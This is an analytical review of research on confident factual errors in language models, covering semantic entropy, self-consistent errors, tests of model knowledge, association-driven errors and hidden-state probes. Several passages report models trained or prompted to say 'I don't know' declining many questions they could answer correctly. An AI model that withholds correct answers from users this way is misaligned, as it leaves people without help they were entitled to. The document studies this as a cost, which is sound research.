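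If seven of the ten answers describe Bellizzi as a composer and three as a jockey, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all ten are "composer", the entropy is 0. If all ten are different, it is ln 10, or 2.30. The full version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities, but simple counting works about as well.

Seven answers of "jockey" and three of "composer" would also give 0.61, because the result doesn't depend on which meaning is correct. Grouping the answers differently can change the result. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. These answers went into separate groups, so the model looked uncertain although it had not contradicted itself.

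A model that outputs "composer" ten times out of ten is confident by consistency. Its answer isn't arbitrary, so it falls outside Farquhar and colleagues' narrower definition of confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* attributes arbitrary answers to a lack of knowledge, but a lack of knowledge doesn't always make answers vary. A model that has learned nothing about Bellizzi could output "politician" every time because so many people with Wikipedia pages are politicians. Its semantic entropy would be 0 even though it had made the answer up.

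### Probable answers and repeated answers

A model often repeats answers that it gives high probability, but how often depends on the sampling temperature. At temperature *T*, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. Low temperatures therefore favour the most likely answer.

A three-token answer with a *p̄* of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95³, or 0.857. At temperature 1, all ten samples would give this answer only 0.857¹⁰, or 21%, of the time. At temperature 0.5, a much less certain answer can look consistent. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 0.2, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first answer's probability to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.94. All fifteen samples would then give that answer 40% of the time.

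In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if all fifteen samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested how well several detectors distinguished each type of error from correct answers.

On TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 for inconsistent errors and 0.45 for self-consistent ones. The low score for self-consistent errors follows almost entirely from their definition. If every such error has an entropy of 0, no correct answer can have less. Suppose 90% of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0. The detector then ties on 90% of the pairs of one error and one correct answer and ranks the other 10% wrongly, which gives an AUROC of 0.45.

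Token probability also did worse on self-consistent errors, falling from 0.71 to 0.54. A probe on the hidden states fell from 0.95 to 0.86. The probe's drop is more informative because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't involve hidden states. These errors seem harder to distinguish from correct answers, but 0.86 is far above chance.

In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Errors collected from a larger model are therefore likely to include a higher proportion of self-consistent ones.

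### How many errors are confident?

Counting confident errors requires a threshold. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the mean confidence of a model's correct answers on the same dataset, and called any wrong answer above that mean a delusion. These are the percentages of TriviaQA errors above the threshold. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

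| Model | Token probability | Repetition | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.7 | 17.1 | 42.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.4 | 41.9 | 71.9 | 29.8 |

Between 17% and 92% of Mistral-7B's errors counted as confident, depending on the measure. The measures also seem to flag partly different errors. When Xu and colleagues averaged the scores from token probability, repetition and P(True), 16.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors counted as confident, fewer than with any of the three alone.

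The threshold probably inflates the figures for stated percentages. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 100% for nine of ten correct answers and 90% for the tenth. The mean is 99%, so every error with a stated confidence of 100% counts as a delusion. A model that gives 100% for nearly every answer will have a very high delusion rate, and this may be what happened with Mistral-7B.

Xu and colleagues describe the confidence of delusions as abnormally high, but many correct answers also score below the threshold, which is the mean confidence of correct answers. If scores were spread evenly around that mean and unrelated to correctness, half of the errors would score above it. The 21% to 32% of errors that do so when confidence is measured by token probability therefore show that this measure separates right from wrong answers imperfectly, not that these errors are a distinct kind.

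#### Prompting and training against confident errors

Xu and colleagues tried six prompts that allowed "I don't know", some much more insistently than others. Under the prompt that produced the most refusals, Llama-3.1-8B declined 40% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had made confident errors and 70% of those on which it had made other errors. It also declined 42% of all the questions, although it had originally got only 29% wrong, so it must have withheld many correct answers. (The paper prints the same text for this prompt and for another under which the model declined only 16%, so at least one of the two is a misprint.)

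They also fine-tuned the models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, replacing wrong answers with "I don't know". They varied the share of such refusals in the training data. These are the percentages of questions that Llama-3.1-8B then declined:

| Refusals in training | Confident errors | Other errors | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7 | 43.9 | 16.6 |
| 50% | 72.7 | 91.3 | 56.9 |
| 90% | 96.2 | 99.1 | 93.4 |

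Training could remove nearly all the confident errors, but only by making the model decline to answer almost every question. At every setting, confident errors were harder to remove than other errors. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to reconsider their answers, the models also kept confident errors more often than other errors.

This is roughly what one would expect from the way they chose the errors. A model told to decline when it is unsure should first decline the questions it is least certain about. Comparing confident errors with equally confident correct answers would be more useful. The first row of the table allows a rough comparison, since an overall refusal rate of 16.6% implies that the model declined at most about a tenth of the questions it had originally got right. It declined more than twice that share of its confident errors, so it did not treat them just like correct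 answers.

Xu and colleagues call confident errors "delusions", a term from psychiatry for beliefs that resist contrary evidence. But when they gave Llama-3.1-8B twenty retrieved passages with each question, confident errors fell from 7.3% to 2.6% of all answers and other errors from 21.5% to 6.9%. Both fell by about two thirds, so the confident errors were hardly more resistant to evidence than the others.

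### Confidence before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues used a fixed threshold, counting a wrong answer as confident if *p̄* was at least 0.95. They put 12,509 PopQA questions and 9,758 TriviaQA questions to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model, which had only been pretrained, and its post-trained version. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers. The post-trained models each gave between 560 and 2,061, which was 10 to 35 times as many as their base versions.

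The size of this increase is uncertain, because the preprint's tables conflict. In one table, Mistral-7B's accuracy on all the questions falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training. In another, its accuracy rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Confident errors increase 35-fold for Qwen3-8B in one table and 10-fold in another. Every version shows a large increase, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any particular figure.

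Part of the increase came from the chat format. Mistral-7B's post-trained version made 1,630 confident errors with that format and 864 without it, while the base model made 63. Huang and colleagues say both versions received the same prompt, so they attribute the remaining gap to changes in the model's weights. But in their appendix, the base model's prompt includes an instruction and two solved examples that the post-trained model's prompt lacks.

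Their results for Tulu 3, a series of models based on Llama-3.1-8B, are easier to interpret. Its developers released a version from each stage of post-training, and answers averaged about three tokens throughout. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is calculated from them.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Wrong among confident answers |
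|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 0.3 | 4% |
| After training on example replies | 13.3 | 1.2 | 8% |
| After training on preferences between replies | 21.3 | 2.8 | 12% |
| After training with automatically checked rewards | 24.6 | 3.8 | 13% |

Post-training made the model more confident in general. Confident correct answers nearly quadrupled, but confident errors increased by an even larger factor, so a *p̄* of 0.95 became a less reliable sign that an answer was right.

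Some of the base model's low probabilities may have had little to do with facts. A base model continues text, and after "A:" it might assign some probability to starting with "The" or a quotation mark. Post-training teaches it a standard way to reply, which raises the probability of the answer's first word whether or not that word is correct.

### Where the true answer ranks

Huang and colleagues also examined whether the true answer was a close runner-up when a model was confidently wrong. For 500 confident errors from each of two models, they ranked every token in the vocabulary by its probability of starting the reply. They then found the rank of the true answer's first token, taking the best rank when several spellings were possible.

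| Model | Questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |

They conclude that the models had stored many of the TriviaQA answers but lacked many of the PopQA ones. This is plausible because TriviaQA asks about better-known subjects, but the ranks alone are weak evidence for it.

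A true token can rank high even when the model knows nothing about the subject. When a question asks for someone's occupation, a model will give most common occupations a fairly high rank. "Jockey" might rank 42nd for Bellizzi, which is near the top of Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, but it might rank just as high for everybody else. Its rank would show that the model had learned something about Bellizzi only if it were higher for him than for similar people who were not jockeys.

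Many answers may also share the same first token. If a model names Gary Kurtz instead of Gary Ross as the producer of *Big*, the true answer's first token, "Gary", may rank first even though the model's answer is wrong. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the true answer's first token ranked first in 2% of the PopQA cases and 7% of the TriviaQA cases.

A model can rank the true token highly and still be far from choosing it. When the true token ranked second to fifth, its logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) was a median of 4.5 to 5.3 below that of the chosen token, depending on the model. A gap of that size makes the chosen token about 90 to 200 times as probable.

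A low rank also does not prove that the model lacks the fact. The model might have started a correct reply with "horse" instead of "jockey", or recalled the fact if the question had been worded differently. When one token has a probability above 0.95, the others share less than 0.05, and some of the top ranks go to punctuation and word fragments. For Mistral-7B, these made up 27% of the tokens ranked second to fifth.

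### What a threshold selects

Changing the confidence threshold can reverse a comparison between models. At 0.95, a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on conversations made 13 confident errors, against 186 for its base model. At 0.80, the fine-tuned model made more than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. The fine-tuned model tended to answer in full sentences of about eleven tokens, so uncertainty about the phrasing kept most of its errors below 0.95.

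Xu and colleagues' threshold is the model's mean confidence in its correct answers, so it shifts when the model's confidence does. If post-training raises confidence equally for right and wrong answers, the threshold rises too, and the number of delusions may hardly change, even though the number of errors above a fixed threshold of 0.95 could multiply.

A high confidence threshold removes many errors in which the model's probability was split among several answers, and keeps more of those in which a repeated falsehood, a strong association or a common default led the model to a single answer. Xu and colleagues produced errors of the second kind by training a model on questions about fictional entities, with some wrong answers mixed in. Confident errors increased faster when the wrong answers to a question were mostly identical than when they varied.

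But repeated falsehoods probably don't account for most confident errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If both models had learned common misconceptions from the web, their errors would probably overlap more, though the larger model may have learned the correct answer in some cases.

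Grading mistakes make up a larger share of confident wrong answers at high thresholds, because a model tends to be confident when it is right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers graded wrong are actually correct, and that the threshold keeps 60% of these but only 10% of the real errors. That leaves 30 correct answers and 95 real errors, so the mislabelled share rises from 5% to 24%. Huang and colleagues had two annotators check 500 confident errors, and they found only 7 doubtful. But the annotators worked from the gold answer and its aliases, so they could easily have missed a correct answer about a different person with the same name.

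The correct answers need the same confidence threshold as the errors. If a researcher compares errors above 0.95 with all correct answers, a probe can separate many of them by detecting high confidence, which would be a sign of error in this sample. Applying the threshold to both groups prevents this, but it also removes correct answers the model was unsure of, probably including many about obscure people. Famous facts and safe guesses, such as "football" for a Brazilian athlete, will then make up a larger share of the correct answers.

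Wrong and correct answers may differ in confidence even when both meet the same confidence threshold. Huang and colleagues compared 500 confident errors from Mistral-7B with 500 correct answers, all with a *p̄* of at least 0.95. Within this range, *p̄* still distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.66, so a probe could reach that score by measuring confidence alone. Pairing each error with a correct answer of nearly equal *p̄* would remove most of this difference.

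## Errors from missing knowledge, errors despite knowledge and errors from association

A model can give two wrong answers with equal confidence but for different reasons. It may never have learned the true answer, or it may have learned it but failed to produce it. It may also have answered with something it associates with the subject, such as naming Tom Hanks, the star of *Big*, as the film's producer. Errors from association overlap with the other two kinds, because a model could name Hanks whether or not it had learned who produced the film.

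To sort errors in this way, a researcher first has to decide what counts as knowing a fact.

### Tests of knowledge

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it once, as Mallen and colleagues did with PopQA. However, a model can pass this test with a lucky guess, or fail it when it would have answered correctly had the question been worded slightly differently.

Asking a question in several wordings helps detect lucky guesses, but a researcher has to choose how many of the answers must be right. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly each time and its guesses are independent, four wordings give it a 59% chance of passing when one right answer is enough (1 − 0.8⁴) and a 0.16% chance when all four must be right (0.2⁴). Real guesses aren't independent, so a model can pass even the strict version without knowing the answer. For example, a model that answers "politician"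 to everything will pass for George Rankin, who was a politician.

Sampling several answers to the same wording doesn't catch such default answers either.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a test that doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to produce. They collect many candidate answers to a question, give each a score, and count how often a true candidate scores higher than a false one:

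*K* = (true–false pairs in which the true answer scores higher)/(all true–false pairs).

A model has perfect knowledge of a fact if *K* is 1. The full definition also averages over wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computation. *K* depends on how the candidate answers are scored. The score can be the probability that the model produces the answer, or P(True), the model's own rating of whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe that reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the candidate answer together.

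#### One question, several results

One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | True? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
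| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma's most probable answer is "BMW", so it fails a test that scores only that answer. In 1,000 samples at temperature 1, it should produce "Volvo" about 12 times, so it passes if one correct sample is enough and fails if most samples must be correct. Measured by the probe's scores, Gemma has perfect knowledge, even though it never produced the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

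The question contains the word "Volvo", so a classifier that preferred candidates repeating a word from the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. This item therefore doesn't establish that Gemma knows who made the bus.

The overall results are stronger evidence. Gekhman and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe gave a higher average *K* than any score based on the model's output. The average relative gap was 40%, but it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so it may depend a lot on the model.

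In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every false candidate although the model had never produced it. Some of these cases could be luck. With only four false candidates, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single gold answer first one time in five, but with dozens it would rarely do so.

Knowledge in this sense is also hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the gold answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, which requires already having the answer. A study of confabulation could therefore count the same question as unknown if the model has to produce the answer, but as known if it only has to recognise it.

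### When a model misses a fact it has learned

*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of errors despite knowledge, tested Llama 2 7B Chat with up to four differently worded prompts for each relation. If the model completed one prompt about a fact correctly and another incorrectly, the incorrect answer counted as a hallucination on a known fact.

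The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it answered that his field was not clear from the biographical information provided, which is closer to a refusal than to a confabulation. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 failures by hand and found that only 109 named a wrong entity. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant.

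They followed the first token of the true answer through the model's layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to earlier hidden states. At the layer where it did best, this token ranked first in 31% of failures on average, compared with 78% of successes. They concluded that when the model failed, it usually hadn't retrieved the fact, though sometimes it had and later layers suppressed it.

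They also trained a classifier to distinguish correct replies from failures, using how the probability of the model's own first token changed from layer to layer. It was 88% accurate. But a failure may start with "not" where a correct reply starts with "mathematics", so the classifier could do well partly by detecting replies that don't name anything. This makes the result weak evidence that confident wrong names have a recognisable internal signature.

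#### Six correct answers, then a different prompt

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, set a stricter standard for knowledge. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and each model answered each question six times, once by choosing the most probable token at each step and five times by sampling at temperature 0.5. They treated a question as known if all six answers contained the gold answer and as unknown if none did, and left out the rest.

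They left out few questions. Their follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), reports that Llama got all six answers right on 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions, none right on 30.6%, and some right on only 3.4%. The low temperature and default guesses such as "football" would both produce repeated answers, so this division may be less clean than it looks.

The labels were fairly stable when Simhi and colleagues changed the temperature, the examples, or the number or length of the answers. Eight versions of the test agreed on over 92% of questions on average. Agreement was lowest, at about 80%, when the prompt contained no solved examples.

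They then asked the known questions again with prompts designed to cause errors:

- In the *truthful* setting, the prompt told the model to be accurate.
- In the *persona* setting, a character such as a nervous student or an old granny asked for help.
- In the *Alice–Bob* setting, the prompt described a weak student who only needed to pass a hard test, and it contained typing errors.
- In the *snowballing* setting, the prompt began with three false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

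*HACK* added a *realistic* setting, with ordinary requests for help and standard instructions. For the three models, the table gives the lowest and highest percentage of known questions that a model now got wrong.

| Setting | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2 | 7.1–10.6 |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
| Alice–Bob | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
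| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

The first four rows are so similar that the pressure in the Alice–Bob prompt can't explain most of the errors. Changing the prompt at all seems to matter more than the new prompt's content. The settings also caused different errors in the same model. In *HACK*, only 29% to 47% of the errors that occurred in either of two settings occurred in both.

I suspect that this partly reflects weakly held answers and guesses.

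Mistral first placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, then in the Pacific when told to be precise. There are few oceans to choose from, so six correct answers don't prove that it had learned the right ocean.

The snowballing results need a different explanation, because a model that continues the pattern of a prompt containing only false answers will give another false one, however well it has learned the truth. For example, Mistral answered that the stars on the US flag are red, and Llama answered that John F. Kennedy was the first chancellor of united Germany. We can learn little from these errors about why a model gets an ordinary question wrong.

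#### Can detectors separate the two kinds?

Simhi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states at the end of the answer to distinguish correct answers, errors on known questions and errors on unknown questions. The three groups were the same size, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The classifier was right 60–70% of the time in the snowballing setting and about 50% of the time in the others. Hidden states therefore carry some information about the kind of error, but the classifier is wrong too often to sort individual answers reliably.

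The two kinds of error also responded differently to correction. Telling the model to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected between 9% and 51% of errors on known questions, but at most 3.2% of errors on unknown ones. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues instead pushed the model's internal states towards those that accompany correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% of errors on unknown ones.

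They regard the second result as validation, because pushing hidden states can't add a fact that the model never learned. But it can replace one guess with another, which will sometimes be right if there are few possible answers. The selection also favours the known questions, because the models had already answered them correctly six times under another prompt, and almost any further change might restore some of those answers. The gap is good evidence that the two groups differ, but not that every question in the first group involves a stored fact.

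### Errors from association

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the answer depended on the subject of the question. The two sets of labels above don't account for where a wrong answer came from.

They illustrate this with Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu but is closely associated with Chicago. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago". This is an associated error, because the model drew its false answer from something it had learned about Obama. They contrast him with Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned nothing. If it gives Portland as her birthplace, the error is unassociated, because the answer has little to do with her.

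The example also gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a correct use of the same association, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. The example works with "taught law" in place of "studied", because the model then uses the same link between Obama and Chicago in one false sentence and one true one.

#### Blocking attention to the subject

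The dataset contains 12,293 prompts made from Wikidata, all about people's fathers, mothers, spouses or dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Cheang and colleagues chose these relations because each has one checkable answer that is hard to guess. They recorded the most probable reply from the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

For each wrong answer, they ran the model again while blocking attention to the words that name the subject. Because attention heads could no longer copy facts from the name, the model had to complete the sentence with almost no information about whom it concerned. They measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the original distribution, *Q* the one after blocking and *M* their average, it is

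JS = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*).

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 as Obama's birthplace, and blocking reduces this to 0.1. If we treat all other answers as one outcome, the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking reduces the probability of "Portland" for Brenda Johnston only from 0.10 to 0.08, the divergence is about 0.0006.

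They set the threshold at the average divergence of the correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated:

| Group | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

For LLaMA, 16% of the errors were labelled "associated". The labels don't show whether the model had also learned the true answer. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago has very likely also learned that he was born in Honolulu, but a model that names a man's wife as his mother may never have learned his mother's name.

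#### What the groups look like inside the model

In LLaMA's middle layers, the hidden-state vectors at the subject's name were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers, while those for associated errors were about as long as those for correct answers. At the last token, the states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity to each other of about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with about 0.2 within each of the other two groups. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The greater similarity makes sense if the model has added little about the person, so that its state mostly reflects the template "The name of the father of … is".

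Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Detector based on | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
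| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which require no access to the model, do nearly as well as the hidden states on unassociated errors but are useless on associated ones. A single overall score could hide poor detection of associated errors. If 16% of the errors were associated, a detector with the last-token scores of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated errors would have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or 0.89.

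They also fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions, using 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then declined 82% of new questions from the unassociated group, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. So it was no more likely to withhold an associated error than a correct answer. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions from that group.

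### Do hidden states reflect recall or truth?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling learned knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If they are right, a probe that separates wrong answers from correct ones on obscure subjects mostly detects that the model has little to recall.

The threshold complicates this conclusion. Suppose that dependence on the subject had no connection with truth, and that correct and wrong answers had the same symmetrical spread of divergences. The threshold would then put half the errors in each group. Each unassociated error would have a lower divergence than all the correct answers in the upper half and, on average, half of those in the lower half. A detector that treats low divergence as a sign of error would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, for unassociated errors and 0.25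 for associated ones. Part of the contrast in the results may therefore come from using the threshold to define the groups.

The same reasoning makes the 0.69 less impressive. A probe trained on associated errors could learn to treat *high* divergence as a sign of error, and in this hypothetical case it would reach 0.75 without any information about whether the answers are true.

The average is also a demanding threshold. Many correct answers fall below the average for correct answers, so the same rule would count them as "unassociated". A lower threshold would move some errors into the associated group, so the 16% depends on where the threshold is set.

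Attention is expected to differ between the groups because the labels come from blocking it. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the hidden states as independent support. The states at the subject's name are fairly independent, since the model computes them before passing the information on. The state at the last token is less independent, because most of its information about the subject arrives through the attention they blocked. Page views are the most independent check because they played no part in the labelling, but they show only that associated errors concern subjects about as popular as those of correct answers.

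An answer can also depend on the subject's name without the model recalling facts about the subject. A Russian's patronymic reveals the father's first name, and a Japanese name makes Japanese parents likely. Blocking attention to the name hides these clues too, so a guess based on the name alone could count as associated.

#### Evidence that some information about truth remains

*Inside-Out* uses probes to compare different answers to the same question. The subject is the same for every candidate, so its familiarity can't explain why the true answer scores higher. Its association with each candidate might explain this, but many of the false candidates are answers the model tends to give, and the probe often ranked the true answer above them even when the model was more likely to give a false one. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim, in which hidden states contain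 nothing about truth beyond recall.

Tan and colleagues' probe, described above, also reached 0.86 on errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples. This suggests that stable errors aren't always as hard to detect as the score of 0.69 would suggest, although repeated errors are not the same as associated ones, and differences between the TriviaQA questions may have helped the probe.

A better probe might also find more. Cheang and colleagues read the last token only at the final layer and trained on 2,000 examples, whereas Gekhman and colleagues tried every layer and kept the best. Both models were small, open and without chat training, and all the prompts were short sentences to complete, so we can't infer from these results how a current commercial model represents a false answer about Obama.

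The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in these models, ordinary detectors are good at recognising answers that hardly depend on the subject but poor at recognising false answers that depend on it strongly. A detector's high score on questions about obscure subjects is therefore a bad guide to its performance on questions about famous ones.

### Which wrong names models produce

When a model gives a name without knowing the answer, that name must still come from somewhere. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared wrong answers with the true ones on questions about film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer.

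They report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the true ones or more closely linked to the subject. For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the truth, depending on the dataset, and 20% to 40% appeared with the subject more often. The medians for its wrong answers show that the pattern isn't general:

| Questions | Popularity of the true answer | Popularity of the wrong answer |
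|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 21 | 5 |
| Song performers | 31.5 | 39 |
| Players' birthplaces | 75 | 186 |

For films, the typical wrong director was much less well known than the right one. If right and wrong answers came from the same pool, about half the wrong ones would be more popular than the right ones, so a 40% share is not evidence of a preference for famous names.

The preference is clear for birthplaces. ChatGPT's wrong answers also repeated the same cities, with only 13 different answers per 100 errors, compared with 79 for films. But a big city is a sensible guess because many people are born in one, so a model could name one without being misled by anything it had learned about the player.

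Ni and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a film's director may name its producer instead. This would be an associated error, like naming Hanks as the producer of *Big*, whereas giving a city as a default answer would usually be an unassociated error.

When ChatGPT answered incorrectly, it tended to be more confident if the subject and the answer appeared together more often. After adjusting for the popularity of each, the correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for basketball. For Llama-3-8B, the correlations were 0.27, 0.46 and −0.10. Association may well contribute to confident errors about films and songs, though Ni and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlational.

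Counting shared articles also helped to detect errors. Adding the count to the model's own confidence raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 across six models, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Correct names are usually linked more closely to the subject than wrong ones, although some wrong names are also closely linked to it.

### What a long-tail sample is likely to contain

The best available estimate comes from Cheang and colleagues, who broke down LLaMA's answers by the popularity of the subject. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated errors, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least-viewed subjects and 29% on the most-viewed.

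PopQA probably has a larger share of errors from association on obscure subjects than Cheang and colleagues' data, because many of PopQA's names are ambiguous. A model that confuses two men named George Rankin, for example, may rely heavily on the name and on real facts about the wrong man. Cheang and colleagues used only people as subjects to reduce ambiguity, while PopQA also includes films and books.

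Errors despite knowledge are probably rare, at least by the six-answer test. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 15% of PopQA's 14,000 questions and gets 10% of those wrong because of the prompt. That gives 210 errors despite knowledge and 11,900 from missing knowledge, so the first kind makes up less than 2% of the total. The share would be higher by the ranking test in *Inside-Out*. The models in that paper never produced the gold answer to 9% of the questions even though their probes ranked it first. Those cases equal about 11% of the questions the models got wrong when asked once.

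Most wrong answers in a long-tail sample are therefore probably guesses by a model that can't retrieve the fact and makes little use of the subject. Selecting confident errors would raise the share of associated errors, because LLaMA's unassociated errors came with its probability spread over many names.

Researchers studying associated errors would need far fewer questions if they chose famous subjects from the start. At the rates LLaMA makes these errors, collecting 500 would take about 3,600 questions about the most-viewed subjects or about 50,000 about the least-viewed. The second figure is more than three times the number of questions in PopQA.

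## Separating the model's state from the difficulty of the question

Models get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, and a hidden state contains information about the question as well as about what the model can recall. A probe can therefore predict errors just by detecting hard questions.

Suppose a model correctly answers 400 of 500 questions about famous subjects, but only 100 of 500 about obscure ones. A detector that measures only fame will predict a correct answer for every famous subject and a wrong one for every obscure subject, and it will be right 800 times out of 1,000. Its AUROC will also be 0.80, because it correctly ranks 64% of the pairs of one wrong and one correct answer and ties on another 32%, which count as half.

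Within either group, the detector gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. It is still right on 80% of the famous subjects, but always predicting "correct" would do equally well. It can't identify the 100 famous subjects on which the model fails, which are the cases that most need explaining.

Hidden states carry information about how difficult a question is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports on linear probes that read the hidden state before the answer begins. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard the questions were for human students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model succeeded. Noise in the measured success rates may explain part of the gap.

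### What differs besides correctness

In a sample like PopQA, correct and wrong answers differ in several ways at once:

- Correct answers tend to concern subjects with more page views.
- Some relations, such as sport, are easier to guess than others.
- A yes-or-no question gives a guesser an even chance, whereas a question about a date of birth gives almost none.
- The length of a question often reveals its template, or how many conditions the answer has to meet.
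- A question that mentions 2025 may concern something that happened after the model's training data ended.
- Some questions are worded like stock quiz questions, which the model may have met many times together with their answers.

Grading errors, which cluster in certain types of question, add another difference.

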